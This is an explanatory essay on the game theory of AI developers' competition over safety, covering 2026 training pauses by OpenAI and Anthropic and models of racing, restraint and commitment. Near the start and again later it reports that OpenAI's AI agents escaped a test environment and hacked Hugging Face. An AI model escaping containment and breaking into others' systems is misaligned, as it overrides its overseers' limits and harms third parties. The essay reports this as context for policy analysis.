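# Restraining rival AI developers when one developer bears the cost of safety

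## What happens when one AI developer pays for safety and its rivals do not?

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete for customers, investors, researchers and the lead in their field. They spend different amounts of money and time on making those systems safe. A company that holds back a model for further testing delays its own release, while its competitors can go ahead with theirs. Its caution may lead them to be more careful too, or it may only let them get ahead. Researchers mostly study this question through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

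OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, slowed its own AI development over safety concerns in the summer of 2026. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model named Astra and would slow work on it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models, had just said that the safeguards in its own 186-page report made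 a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic again acted differently in September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early that month, paused training of its most advanced models a few weeks later, and on 28 September held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its predecessor's price and said it generated text at least 30% faster, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*).

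OpenAI gave up revenue when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, and observers expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI also gave up part of its lead while it and a rival were preparing to sell shares to the public. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman later wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The loss of influence is harder to measure, but officials and other companies have more reason to listen to whoever builds the strongest systems. Anthropic has argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

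Slowing down for safety can cause a developer to lose researchers or help it keep them. Good researchers are scarce and tend to want to work at the frontier, so a company that falls behind may lose them. But Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left.

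OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating slowdowns in AI training across companies and countries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In September, Altman talked to employees about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Siddiqui was skeptical, noting that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause may free machines for paying customers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of OpenAI's slowdown was a sacrifice.

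Like OpenAI, Anthropic has held back. In April 2026 it withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave access only to selected technology partners. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* opens with this case. In November Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

### The safety tax

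The *safety tax* is the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in building a system safely. OpenAI has published a rare estimate of one part of it. The company now runs automated monitors over its models during training and testing, and it estimates that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The figure varies widely between workloads and excludes engineers' time and the weeks of delay.

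Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, listed the disadvantages a careful company can face in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Such a company spends more on data, testing and research. It may accept worse performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, or decline to build a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. It may also lose the advantages of being first, which include customers who find it inconvenient to switch later and early access to scarce chips, data and talent.

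It is uncertain how much a developer loses by finishing after its rivals. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that arriving second is often better in other industries, because a follower can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes. Where that holds, a developer loses little by taking longer and faces little pressure to cut corners. They therefore analyze the more pessimistic case, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

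Some safety work also pays for itself, because buyers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts award damages, and an accident ruins a reputation. Even a company with no competitors would do that work. A company has less reason to take precautions that mainly protect other people, such as the owners of a website that an AI agent might break into, because it pays for them and collects little of the benefit. Competition weakens that reason further, since rivals can get ahead while the company does the work.

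*Unilateral restraint* means slowing down or taking precautions when rivals have no obligation to do the same. OpenAI's pauses were unilateral. Its written policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pause development at the "critical" threshold but did not bind Anthropic or Google.

### Two games

In a simple model, two developers can each be careful or careless, where "careless" means only that a developer skips precautions the other would like to see. Each gets a payoff, a single number representing everything it cares about, including profit and the chance of a disaster. A developer's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other's choice. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither developer can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice.

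In the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after two suspects who must each decide whether to inform on the other, the payoffs might be these, with the developer's number first and the rival's second:

| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer careless** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, the developer gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being careless. If the rival is careless, the developer gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. The developer therefore does better by being careless whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. The only equilibrium is for both to be careless, which gives each of them 1, though both would prefer to be careful and get 3 each.

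Trusting its rival does not give a developer a reason to be careful. Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful then brings the developer 3*p* on average, and being careless brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Carelessness is ahead by 1 + *p*, so with these numbers, the surer a developer is that its rival will be careful, the more it expects to gain by exploiting it.

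The *stag hunt* takes its name from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It needs only modest changes to the numbers:

| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer careless** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer facing a careful rival now gets 4 if it is careful and 3 if it is careless. If the rival is careless, the developer still does better by being careless too, getting 2 instead of 0. There are two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both careless, and which one they reach depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from carelessness. Care is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is at least 2/3.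 If *p* is 0.5, the developer will be careless, since it expects 2.5 from carelessness and 2 from care. If *p* is 0.8, it will be careful, since it expects 3.2 from care and 2.8 from carelessness.

Unilateral restraint can change a rival's behavior here. Suppose that both developers are racing because each gives the other an even chance of being careful, and one of them then visibly shelves a model. If the rival takes this as evidence and raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, its best response switches from racing to care, even if it acts only out of self-interest. The first developer gives up a certain payoff of 2 for a payoff of 4 if the rival follows and 0 if it does not, so the attempt is worth making if it thinks the chance of being followed is above one half.

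The same gesture fails in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Even a rival that is certain of the developer's restraint will race, because it gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, and the restrained developer gets 0. But Askell and colleagues note that when the same companies meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make the payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. They also warn that if AI progress is very fast, the contest may be closer to a single round, with little time to punish or reward anyone. That warning looks more pressing now than it did in 2019.

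### Which game are AI developers playing?

Journalists and researchers usually describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, because in each of them developers do better if all are careful than if all are careless, and a developer that is careful alone does worst. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals were being careful, and reassurance will not help if it would still race.

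Askell and colleagues' general condition is that it is rational for a developer to be careful when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Here *p* is the probability that the rival is careful. The developer's payoff is *a* when both are careful, *b* when only it is careful, *c* when only the rival is careful, and *d* when both are careless. The paper's five factors that favour cooperation correspond to these five quantities.

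| Factor | Quantity | Something that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* goes up | Developers let others see how they test their models |
| Shared upside | *a* goes up | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | *b* goes up | A late entrant can still win customers |
| Low advantage | *c* goes down | Courts make a careless developer pay for harm |
| Shared downside | *d* goes down | One accident would bring harsh regulation on the whole industry |

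In the stag hunt above, changing any of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, changes to the four payoffs are far from equally effective. Only *a* and *c* matter when the rival is careful, so only shared upside and low advantage can remove the temptation to exploit it. For example, if followers could catch up quickly, a lone careless developer might earn 2.5 instead of 5, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, again with a threshold of 2/3.

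Making joint carelessness more dangerous removes only part of the incentive to race. If *d*, the payoff when both developers are careless, falls from 1 to −4 in the prisoner's dilemma to represent a serious risk of catastrophe, a developer facing a careless rival does better by being careful and getting 0. But a developer facing a careful rival still does better by racing and getting 5, so one developer's restraint gives the other a reason to race. Game theorists call this game *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

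The events of 2026 strengthen the incentives both to race and to be careful. Close competition among the leading developers increases the benefit of racing ahead alone, as Askell and colleagues predicted, and so do the coming share sales. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. But the Hugging Face break-in damaged the developer whose agents carried it out, and careless developers also lose researchers, a penalty that no court has to enforce. Askell and colleagues also think that motives other than profit, such as not wanting to hurt people, mostly favour care.

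Public statements by AI companies and their staff don't establish whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that urges Washington to back an international framework able to slow development. Axios reports that the signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any company to slow down alone, and that Altman called pacing "in everyone's interest". Players in either game would say the same, since in both they do better when everyone is careful than when no one is. The request for a government framework may be slightly more informative. In a stag hunt, developers would only need to reassure each other, so people who ask for an outside authority doubt either that companies would keep their word or that reassurance could ever be strong enough.

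Anthropic's conduct is just as hard to interpret. Its decision to carry on in August could be the best response in a prisoner's dilemma, or the choice of a player in a stag hunt that did not trust its rivals to cooperate. Anthropic would reject both accounts, because it held that its safeguards were already sufficient. When it released Sonnet 5.5, it added protections against hacking that it had previously kept for stronger models, so it too bore a safety tax, in a different form. Askell and colleagues admit that a clean split between cooperating and defecting is one of their simplifications. In practice, companies can be more or less careful and may fall short without meaning to, and without an agreed standard, rivals may not know what counts as a breach.

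The model also simplifies the number of players, and reassurance gets harder as more companies reach the frontier. If one careless company is enough to spoil the result for everyone, a developer in the stag hunt needs to be 2/3 sure that *all* its rivals will be careful. If the rivals act independently, it needs to be about 82% sure of each when there are two, and about 90% sure of each when there are four.

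### Ways to influence a rival

A developer that wants its rivals to take more care has several things it can try to change.

- **Their payoffs:** it can offer a share of its winnings to rivals that hold back, or support laws that make carelessness expensive.
- **Their beliefs:** it can show, in a way that rivals can check, that it is holding back itself.
- **The price of their safety measures:** it can publish methods that make precautions cheaper, such as a monitoring system that needs less than 20% extra computing power.
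- **The rules they work under:** it can press for a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer at once, as OpenAI did in November when it proposed shared safety standards.

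## If one developer slows down, how do its rivals respond?

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer can only be careful or careless. Real developers choose how careful to be, and several researchers have built models in which each developer sets its own level of safety or speed of research. In most of these models, developers choose only once, so nobody can later punish a careless rival or reward a careful one. A developer can still influence the others if it commits to its choice before they make theirs.

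### A race in which only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's AI can do harm, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

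A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A developer with zero enmity does not mind who builds the safe AI, while one with full enmity (*e* = 1) thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking therefore gives the laggard a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard prefers to overtake when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses exactly Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*.

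With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. It wins, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the leader instead commits to complete safety before the laggard chooses, the laggard can win with any safety level below 0.7. It picks one just under that because it wants its own AI to work. The risk of disaster falls to just over 30%, but the laggard builds the AI.

The leader's restraint makes its rival more careful here, because the rival no longer has to skip as many precautions to get ahead. The leader's own payoff drops from 0.3 to 0. A leader with full enmity would never make such a commitment, though one that cared only about avoiding disaster would. The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not let developers commit first, but these results follow from its definitions.

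A half-hearted commitment can be worse than none. In the same race, with full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the outcome depends on how much safety the leader promises:

| Leader's commitment | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (it chooses 0.3) | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | Laggard | just under 0.2 | just over 80% |
| 0.6 | Laggard | just under 0.3 | just over 70% |
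| 0.8 | Laggard | just under 0.5 | just over 50% |
| 1 | Laggard | just under 0.7 | just over 30% |

A leader that promises a safety level of 0.5 loses the race, and the laggard still has to be reckless to win it. At full enmity, committing to complete safety reduces the danger only if the lead is smaller than 0.5. With a lead of 0.6, for example, an uncommitted leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a risk of 40%. If it commits to complete safety instead, the laggard has to lower its own safety level below 0.4 to overtake it, and the risk rises to 60%.

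Less hostile developers may do better by letting a rival win. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is only 0.1, a leader that makes no commitment chooses a safety level of 0.2 and expects a payoff of 0.2. If it instead commits to complete safety, the laggard wins with a safety level just under 0.9. The former leader then gets half the value of a success that is almost 90% likely, or about 0.45, more than twice its expected payoff from winning.

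A third developer can undo all this. Suppose that in the race with full enmity and a lead of 0.3, another rival is 0.1 behind the laggard. If the leader commits to complete safety, the other two race each other, and the one in front can't raise its safety level above 0.1 without losing its lead. The risk of disaster rises from 70% to 90%.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues were mainly interested in what makes the race dangerous when nobody commits. They assumed that each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compared three cases: no developer knows any capability, including its own; each knows only its own; and everyone knows everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

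| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five developers, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two developers, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race usually becomes more dangerous as more developers join. When developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', each of *n* developers chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. A developer suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely, so it has less reason to take precautions. Enmity raises the danger because it makes losing worse.

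Information raises the danger because developers can see when they need to take risks. A developer that knows it is weak will cut corners to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut them to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues found that if enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when developers know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own. They also found that adding rivals reduces the danger if developers know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak developer that took risks.

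If a developer follows the advice to build trust through openness and lets rivals see how it tests its models, it may reassure them that it is careful, but it may also show them how close they are to catching up.

### A shared hazard and a prize

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is a strong one, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead lets every developer add to the danger throughout development.

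Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

The danger is expressed as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In Gan's model, slower research usually lowers the cumulative hazard, because developers learn more about safety before they reach each new level of capability.

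A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's payoff. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a *stake*, the value of its business whether or not it becomes the commercial leader. One of them also wins the *prize*, which represents the value of commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth three times each one's stake. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together.

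A developer in this model has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. If all three are level, the month costs it something in two ways:

- **Waiting:** It gets its payoff a month later, which Gan counts as a loss of 0.25%.
- **Losing ground:** Its chance of the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected payoff.

The developer therefore loses 2.75% in all by delaying. The delay lowers the risk of catastrophe only from the developer's own research, which accounts for a third of the total, so a month's delay by one developer reduces the total risk by a third as much as a month's delay by everyone. A developer will delay on its own only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the total risk by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

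Gan calls this figure the developer's hurdle. The general formula is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the chance of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain. In the main example, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so most of the hurdle comes from the contest for the prize.

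Under a common rule, the hurdle is only 0.25% a month. All the developers arrive later together, so none falls behind the others, and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The developers would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

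Gan then held one of the three developers at a slower speed and worked out how the other two would respond. The last column below compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall from applying the same limit to all three.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk with one restrained | Risk under a common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
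| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one developer slows to the common-rule speed, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's formula would give a probability of 61%, so the developer's own slowdown accounts for about 14 percentage points of the fall and its rivals' response for about 4.

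The rivals slow down so little because they are still racing each other. With the third developer far behind, each has an almost even chance of winning the prize but would still lose ground by delaying a month, so its hurdle falls only from 8.3% to about 7.6%.

Restraint is expensive for the developer that practices it. It finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1%. If a developer's stake counts as 1, Gan's formulas give these expected payoffs:

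| | Restrained developer | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One slows to the common-rule speed | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Common rule | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The restrained developer loses about a fifth of its payoff, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. All three would do much better under a common rule, but Gan finds that each would then gain by speeding up again. The situation is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt.

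These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, and then set κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The 8.3% hurdle follows from that assumption, not from measurements of how any company behaves. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces a race at that speed.

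The results also change if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe in a race at 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The racing hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the common-rule hurdle instead of 33 times. The contest for the prize explains less than half of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes of racing. The rest comes from each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. If one developer held back and its rivals did not respond at all, the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 25% to about 18.5%.

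Some of the model's simplifications probably make restraint look worse for a developer than it is. Gan leaves out what developers earn from customers during the takeoff period, although a company that trains less has more machines to serve them. Other simplifications make slowing down look better than it is. In the model, the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and safety research keeps producing useful knowledge throughout. If it produced none, a slower developer would only be exposed to the danger for longer. The fixed research shares could bias the results in either direction, since real companies can respond to a rival's pause by copying it or by speeding up to exploit it.

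### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

Gan shows that rivals may slow down or speed up in response. If all *N* developers are level and one slows a little, the others slow too when the prize divided by the stake is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. This threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five.

This condition results from two effects. When one developer falls behind, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. That gives the rival a reason to slow down, and the reason is stronger if the prize is large. But with three or more developers, the rivals also get closer to an even chance of winning, where a month's head start makes the most difference, and this gives them a reason to speed up. If there are only two developers and they are level, each already has an even chance,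 so only the first effect matters and the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize.

A large prize thus makes developers race harder, but it also makes rivals more likely to slow down when one developer does. Gan's main example, with three developers and a prize of three times the stake, is exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown has almost no effect on rivals. The large slowdowns in the table do affect rivals, because they change the rivals' chances enough for the first effect to outweigh the second.

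The number of rivals matters just as much in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In the paper's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond an unknown limit it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The least restricted system alone determines the risk, so a developer that is more careful than another gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same restrictions, and the developer that most wants to win determines how loose those are.

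Polborn gives an example in which developers value avoiding a catastrophe ten times as much as winning, but still risk one. If a small advantage in strength is very likely to decide the contest, the formula for this example gives a 42% probability of catastrophe with two developers and 39% with three.

Suppose one of the two developers in this example commits to restrictions that carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Its rival needs only slightly looser restrictions to be almost certain of winning, and by Polborn's formulas the rival's best response is to accept a risk of about 11%. The commitment reduces the probability of catastrophe from 42% to 11%, though the rival again wins. With three developers, the same commitment slightly raises the probability, from 39% to 42%, because the other two race each other.

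So in all three models, a developer that slows down restrains a single rival more effectively than several. If it has only one serious competitor, that competitor can slow down too. But if OpenAI stopped, Anthropic and Google would still be racing each other.

### Does having more developers make the race more dangerous?

Researchers disagree about how rivals respond, even when no developer makes a commitment. In Gan's main example, the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% probability.

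Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more developers mean more danger. In their model, developers divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are split among more developers, a larger share goes to speed. Past a certain number, developers keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a developer that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

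Giving every developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at that critical number of developers. When there are few developers, extra resources can make the race safer, because developers spend some of them on safety.

In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, two developers are the worst case, as long as the prize is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. With many rivals, a slightly stronger system is less likely to decide who wins, so a developer gains less by loosening restrictions. The danger to the developer itself does not shrink in the same way, because a catastrophe that kills it is just as bad for it however many others die. With five developers, the probability of catastrophe in Polborn's example is 32%.

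Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about an additional developer. Gan's main example holds the total hazard at any given speed fixed and divides it among the developers, so when there are more of them, each has less reason to worry about its own contribution. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's causes all the extra risk. Gan also tries a version in which each new developer brings its own hazard, which seems more realistic because something can go wrong at any company that trains its own frontier models. In that version, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three developers, and with more than three, each may go more slowly. Total risk still rises with each added developer, up to the five Gan tested.

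Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about commitments. According to UChicago Harris, if one developer can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off. Gan's result suggests that this depends on the size of the prize and the number of competitors. In both models, a commitment works only if rivals believe it, and neither covers how a company could make it believable.

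### Rivals that are behind

Most of these calculations assume that the developers start level, but a pause may also let a weaker rival catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines this possibility for states that compete over technologies such as military AI. Each state can deploy a technology early, while it is still risky for both sides, or wait until the state knows how to make the technology safer.

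Stafford and his co-authors find that the effect of a laggard catching up depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it draws level, so a leader that pauses could increase the danger by letting it catch up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it is willing to cut corners for a chance of winning. Letting it catch up then reduces the shared risk, because it no longer has to gamble.

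By this account, a smaller American lead over China would be more dangerous if Chinese developers are holding back because they see little chance of winning, and less dangerous if they are already taking risks to catch up. American companies that worry about China often assume that a smaller lead is always more dangerous. A company that announces a pause without knowing how Chinese developers are behaving could increase or reduce the danger.

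Stafford and his co-authors also cast doubt on trying to influence rivals by giving them better safety methods. If competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, they may go ahead once those technologies become somewhat safer. This *risk compensation* can cancel part of the benefit or even increase the overall danger. Gan finds a milder form, in which developers that have to spend more on safety also race faster, but the risk still falls. Publishing a cheap monitoring system would therefore do the most good if rivals are already using dangerous models, and might do harm if the danger has been deterring them.

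## Can rivals restrain each other without an agreement?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh open their 2026 paper *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

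Developers may be able to restrain each other without an agreement. They see each other's releases, hear about each other's pauses and can change their own plans in response, so a developer may hold back because it fears what its rivals would do if it didn't.

### The threat of future racing

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, once for each generation of models. As before, each gets 3 in a round if both are careful and 1 if both are careless, and a careless developer gets 5 against a careful one. Each developer is careful until the other is careless, and then is careless forever. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*.

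The threat works only if a developer cares enough about the future. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A developer that is always careful gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Care yields at least as much as cheating when δ is at least 0.5. In general, the condition is δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff from exploiting a careful rival, *R* the payoff when both are careful and *P* the payoff when both are careless.

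A company that wants a 10% return on its money values next year's profit at about 0.9 of this year's, well above the required 0.5. But the discount factor δ also has to include the chance that there will be another round. If each round has an even chance of being the last, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the threat is too weak. Slow detection also weakens the threat. If a developer can cheat for *k* rounds before its rival notices, the condition becomes δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.5. When δ is 0.8, cooperation is still possible with a delay of three rounds but not four.

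The threat fails completely if both developers know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to be careful in that round, because no round follows it. So the threat can't keep them careful in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

AI developers don't know which generation of models will be the last to matter, but a decisive lead would have a similar effect. Suppose a developer that cheats has a probability *q* of getting so far ahead that it collects 5 in every later round, whatever its rival does. The discount factor then has to be at least 1/(2(1 − *q*)) for restraint to last. If *q* is 0.25, the minimum rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If *q* is 0.5 or more, even a very patient developer will cheat.

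Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, *q* is small and the threat of future racing keeps much of its deterrent effect. But a developer that believes it could win outright will still be tempted to race, even if it is wrong.

The threat must also be credible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two governments that have both paused and examines whether one would restart development after catching the other cheating. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each government and strategic control is worth another 4. Restarting wins back half of that control, but the government has only a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Extra development subtracts 0.6, and the increase in the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40% subtracts another 0.2.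 The gain exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the threat is credible in this example.

With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the same government would tolerate the cheating if a race carried more than about a 53% risk of catastrophe, because restarting the race would no longer be worthwhile. The danger of a race gives both sides a reason to cooperate, but if the danger is too great, the threat to race becomes hard to believe.

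Repeated games of this kind start over each round, while in a race both leads and dangers build up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get only 1 each, so players who considered a single round would see no reason to be safe. But unsafe choices add to a player's risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Both therefore do better by always being safe if the accumulated risk of that loss would exceed about 13%.

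### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) analyzes a race of this kind. Each of two developers chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress, so it never falls.

The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed, *g*, which is also between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable developer is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow as the gap widens. During a pause, the hazard lasts until the threshold catches up with that developer. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

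Developers in this model care only about profit. Progress at full speed raises a developer's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if both advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- **Racing:** a developer always goes at full speed.
- **Pacing:** developers that are level race until they reach the safety threshold and then move up with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it.

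Suppose the two developers are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). With a discount rate of *r*, each developer's future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end those profits. A constant hazard λ has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate, so future profits from racing are worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) times current yearly profit.

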